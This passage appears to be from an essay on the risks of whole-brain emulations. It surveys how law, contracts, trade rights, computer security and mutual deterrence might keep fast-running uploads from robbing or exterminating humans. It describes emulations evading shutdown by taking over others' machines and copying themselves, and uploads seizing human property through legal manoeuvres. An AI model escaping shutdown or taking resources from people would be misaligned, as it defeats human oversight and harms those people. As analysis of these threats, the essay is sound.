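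Caplan and Hanson debated at the Soho Forum in October 2016. Caplan then reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had admitted to a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson replied in the comments that he had meant to say "at most" 30%, but wasn't sure what he had actually said. His own estimate could therefore be much lower.

Caplan himself doesn't expect the massacre, because he thinks makers would select docile emulations. He thinks it would follow only if emulations were as Hanson pictures them, ordinary people living very fast.

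### Law as protection for the weaker side

Hanson relies on institutions more than on anyone's good nature. In *Prefer law to values*, he asks what you would look for if you had to retire to a foreign country. You would want low prices, some people you liked, and protection from theft. You wouldn't study how its people answer surveys about their values, or choose a country whose people were sickly and stupid so that you could feel superior. He thinks humans should judge vastly more capable robots in the same way, and that it matters most that the robots use the same law with us as they use to keep the peace among themselves.

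*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how such a law could protect people who have no power of their own. Members of a large group commit to side with anyone whom a smaller group attacks. A member who wants to rob the humans must then persuade members who hold most of the group's power to change sides at the same moment, and anyone he approaches may report him. Even members who could safely join him might refuse, because a group that has robbed one minority will find it easier to rob another.

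The same deterrence condition applies here, with other emulations in the maker's place. Suppose an emulation owns property worth 20 and would gain 5 from a successful raid on human property. If the raid creates more than a 25% chance that the other emulations will later rob it of everything, it does better to defend the humans. This holds even if it doesn't like the humans and they can't defend themselves.

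The essay identifies a weak point, a clear line between the victims and everyone else. If the robbers are all on one side of it, each can guess what the others will do without risky conversations, and none has to fear being robbed next. Settlers in the United States, for example, enforced property rights among themselves while taking Native Americans' land, and this did little to endanger the settlers' own titles. The line between minds with bodies and minds without them would be at least as clear.

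Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommends that humans and robots live intermingled and use the same courts, so that many alliances of shared interest include members of both groups. Emulations would be better placed than robots to form such alliances, because many would have living relatives and some would have living originals. The cryptographer's copy, for example, has a human daughter. These ties would weaken if fast copies grew detached, as isolated crews do.

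In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson also proposes enforceable contracts under which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties. He prefers this to Chalmers's ideal of AI systems that we could prove would always keep certain benign values and pass them on to the systems they built. Contracts seem easier than proving anything about a mind's future values, but they still require a court that the younger generation will obey once it is stronger.

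Salib and Goldstein describe how trade might motivate cooperation. They argue that under present law humans and advanced AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a medicine. Each bargain leaves both sides better off, and the prospect of many more can be worth more than anything a side could seize today. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They think a right not to be shut down would achieve much less on its own, since it benefits AI systems only by making humans worse off, and humans couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it.

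Salib and Goldstein admit that these rights would not solve every problem, and emulations would weaken their argument in two ways. First, trading with humans would be very slow for a copy running at 1,000 times human speed, which would experience a five-week delivery as a wait of nearly a century. Second, trade protects people who can offer something that others cannot take by force. Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to keep some value for longer than many people think, because even workers who are better at everything gain by specialising in what they do best. But in Hanson's scenario, humans have retired and live on shares and land, which a stronger party could take. A Scientific American article predicts that very clever uploads would find a way to take them, and they might do it through taxes and lawsuits, without openly breaking any law.

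### Secure computers and private cruelty

Property law for emulations would depend on computer security. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) link the risk of emulation to the balance between attackers and defenders in computing. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processing time, and more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processing time is easy to steal. Under the deterrence condition, one reason may be that an emulation that can break into other people's machines can keep running elsewhere when its maker shuts it down, and can copy itself without paying for hardware.

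Whether scientists should share their methods also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure, and possibly more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour open research and free software. Openness could let many groups start at about the same time, which would help preserve the rough equality that alliances depend on. But if computers are insecure, openness would also help a thief run a stolen brain scan.

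They also conclude that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them might also help by increasing the initial population of emulations. The advice to hurry has become harder to follow since 2014, because processors have improved a great deal while human emulation remains decades away. The first emulations may therefore arrive on hardware that can run them fast or in large numbers from the start.

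If emulations did arrive in large numbers, they might restrain one another. Wyeth suggests that decent emulations could band together against any that turned out badly. Unlike human police, they could watch and respond at the same speed as the emulations they were trying to restrain. This would work best if they came from many different originals, because copies of the same person would be a poor check on one another.

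Mutual enforcement fails when the enforcers can't see violations. The commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* who feared private servers full of emulations also explained why governments might not step in. A democracy is stable partly because its people could overthrow the government if necessary. Emulations locked in someone's private machines could not, so over time the government would serve those who could influence it. The commenter saw the same danger in governments that acquire armies of autonomous drones.

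Wyeth finds this unconvincing as a forecast because nobody can predict the politics of such a world in detail. He hopes the carefully chosen first emulations could shape its laws and culture, and expects people to do far more work on the problem once uploading looks practical. He concedes that the record so far is poor, since countries with laws against animal cruelty also have factory farms. He adds that surveillance might be easier in a world of emulations, but the possible scale of the suffering is much larger.

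Deterrence can work on owners as well. If an owner gains 5 by working his copies to exhaustion and faces a fine of 500, any chance of discovery above 1% makes the cruelty unprofitable. Even 1% may be hard to reach, because the encryption that protects an emulation from thieves also hides it from inspectors. A state could allow emulations to run only in licensed data centres and give each emulation a line to an outside advocate that its owner couldn't cut. But the officials who controlled those centres would have power over every emulation in them, so the emulations would need some protection from the officials too.
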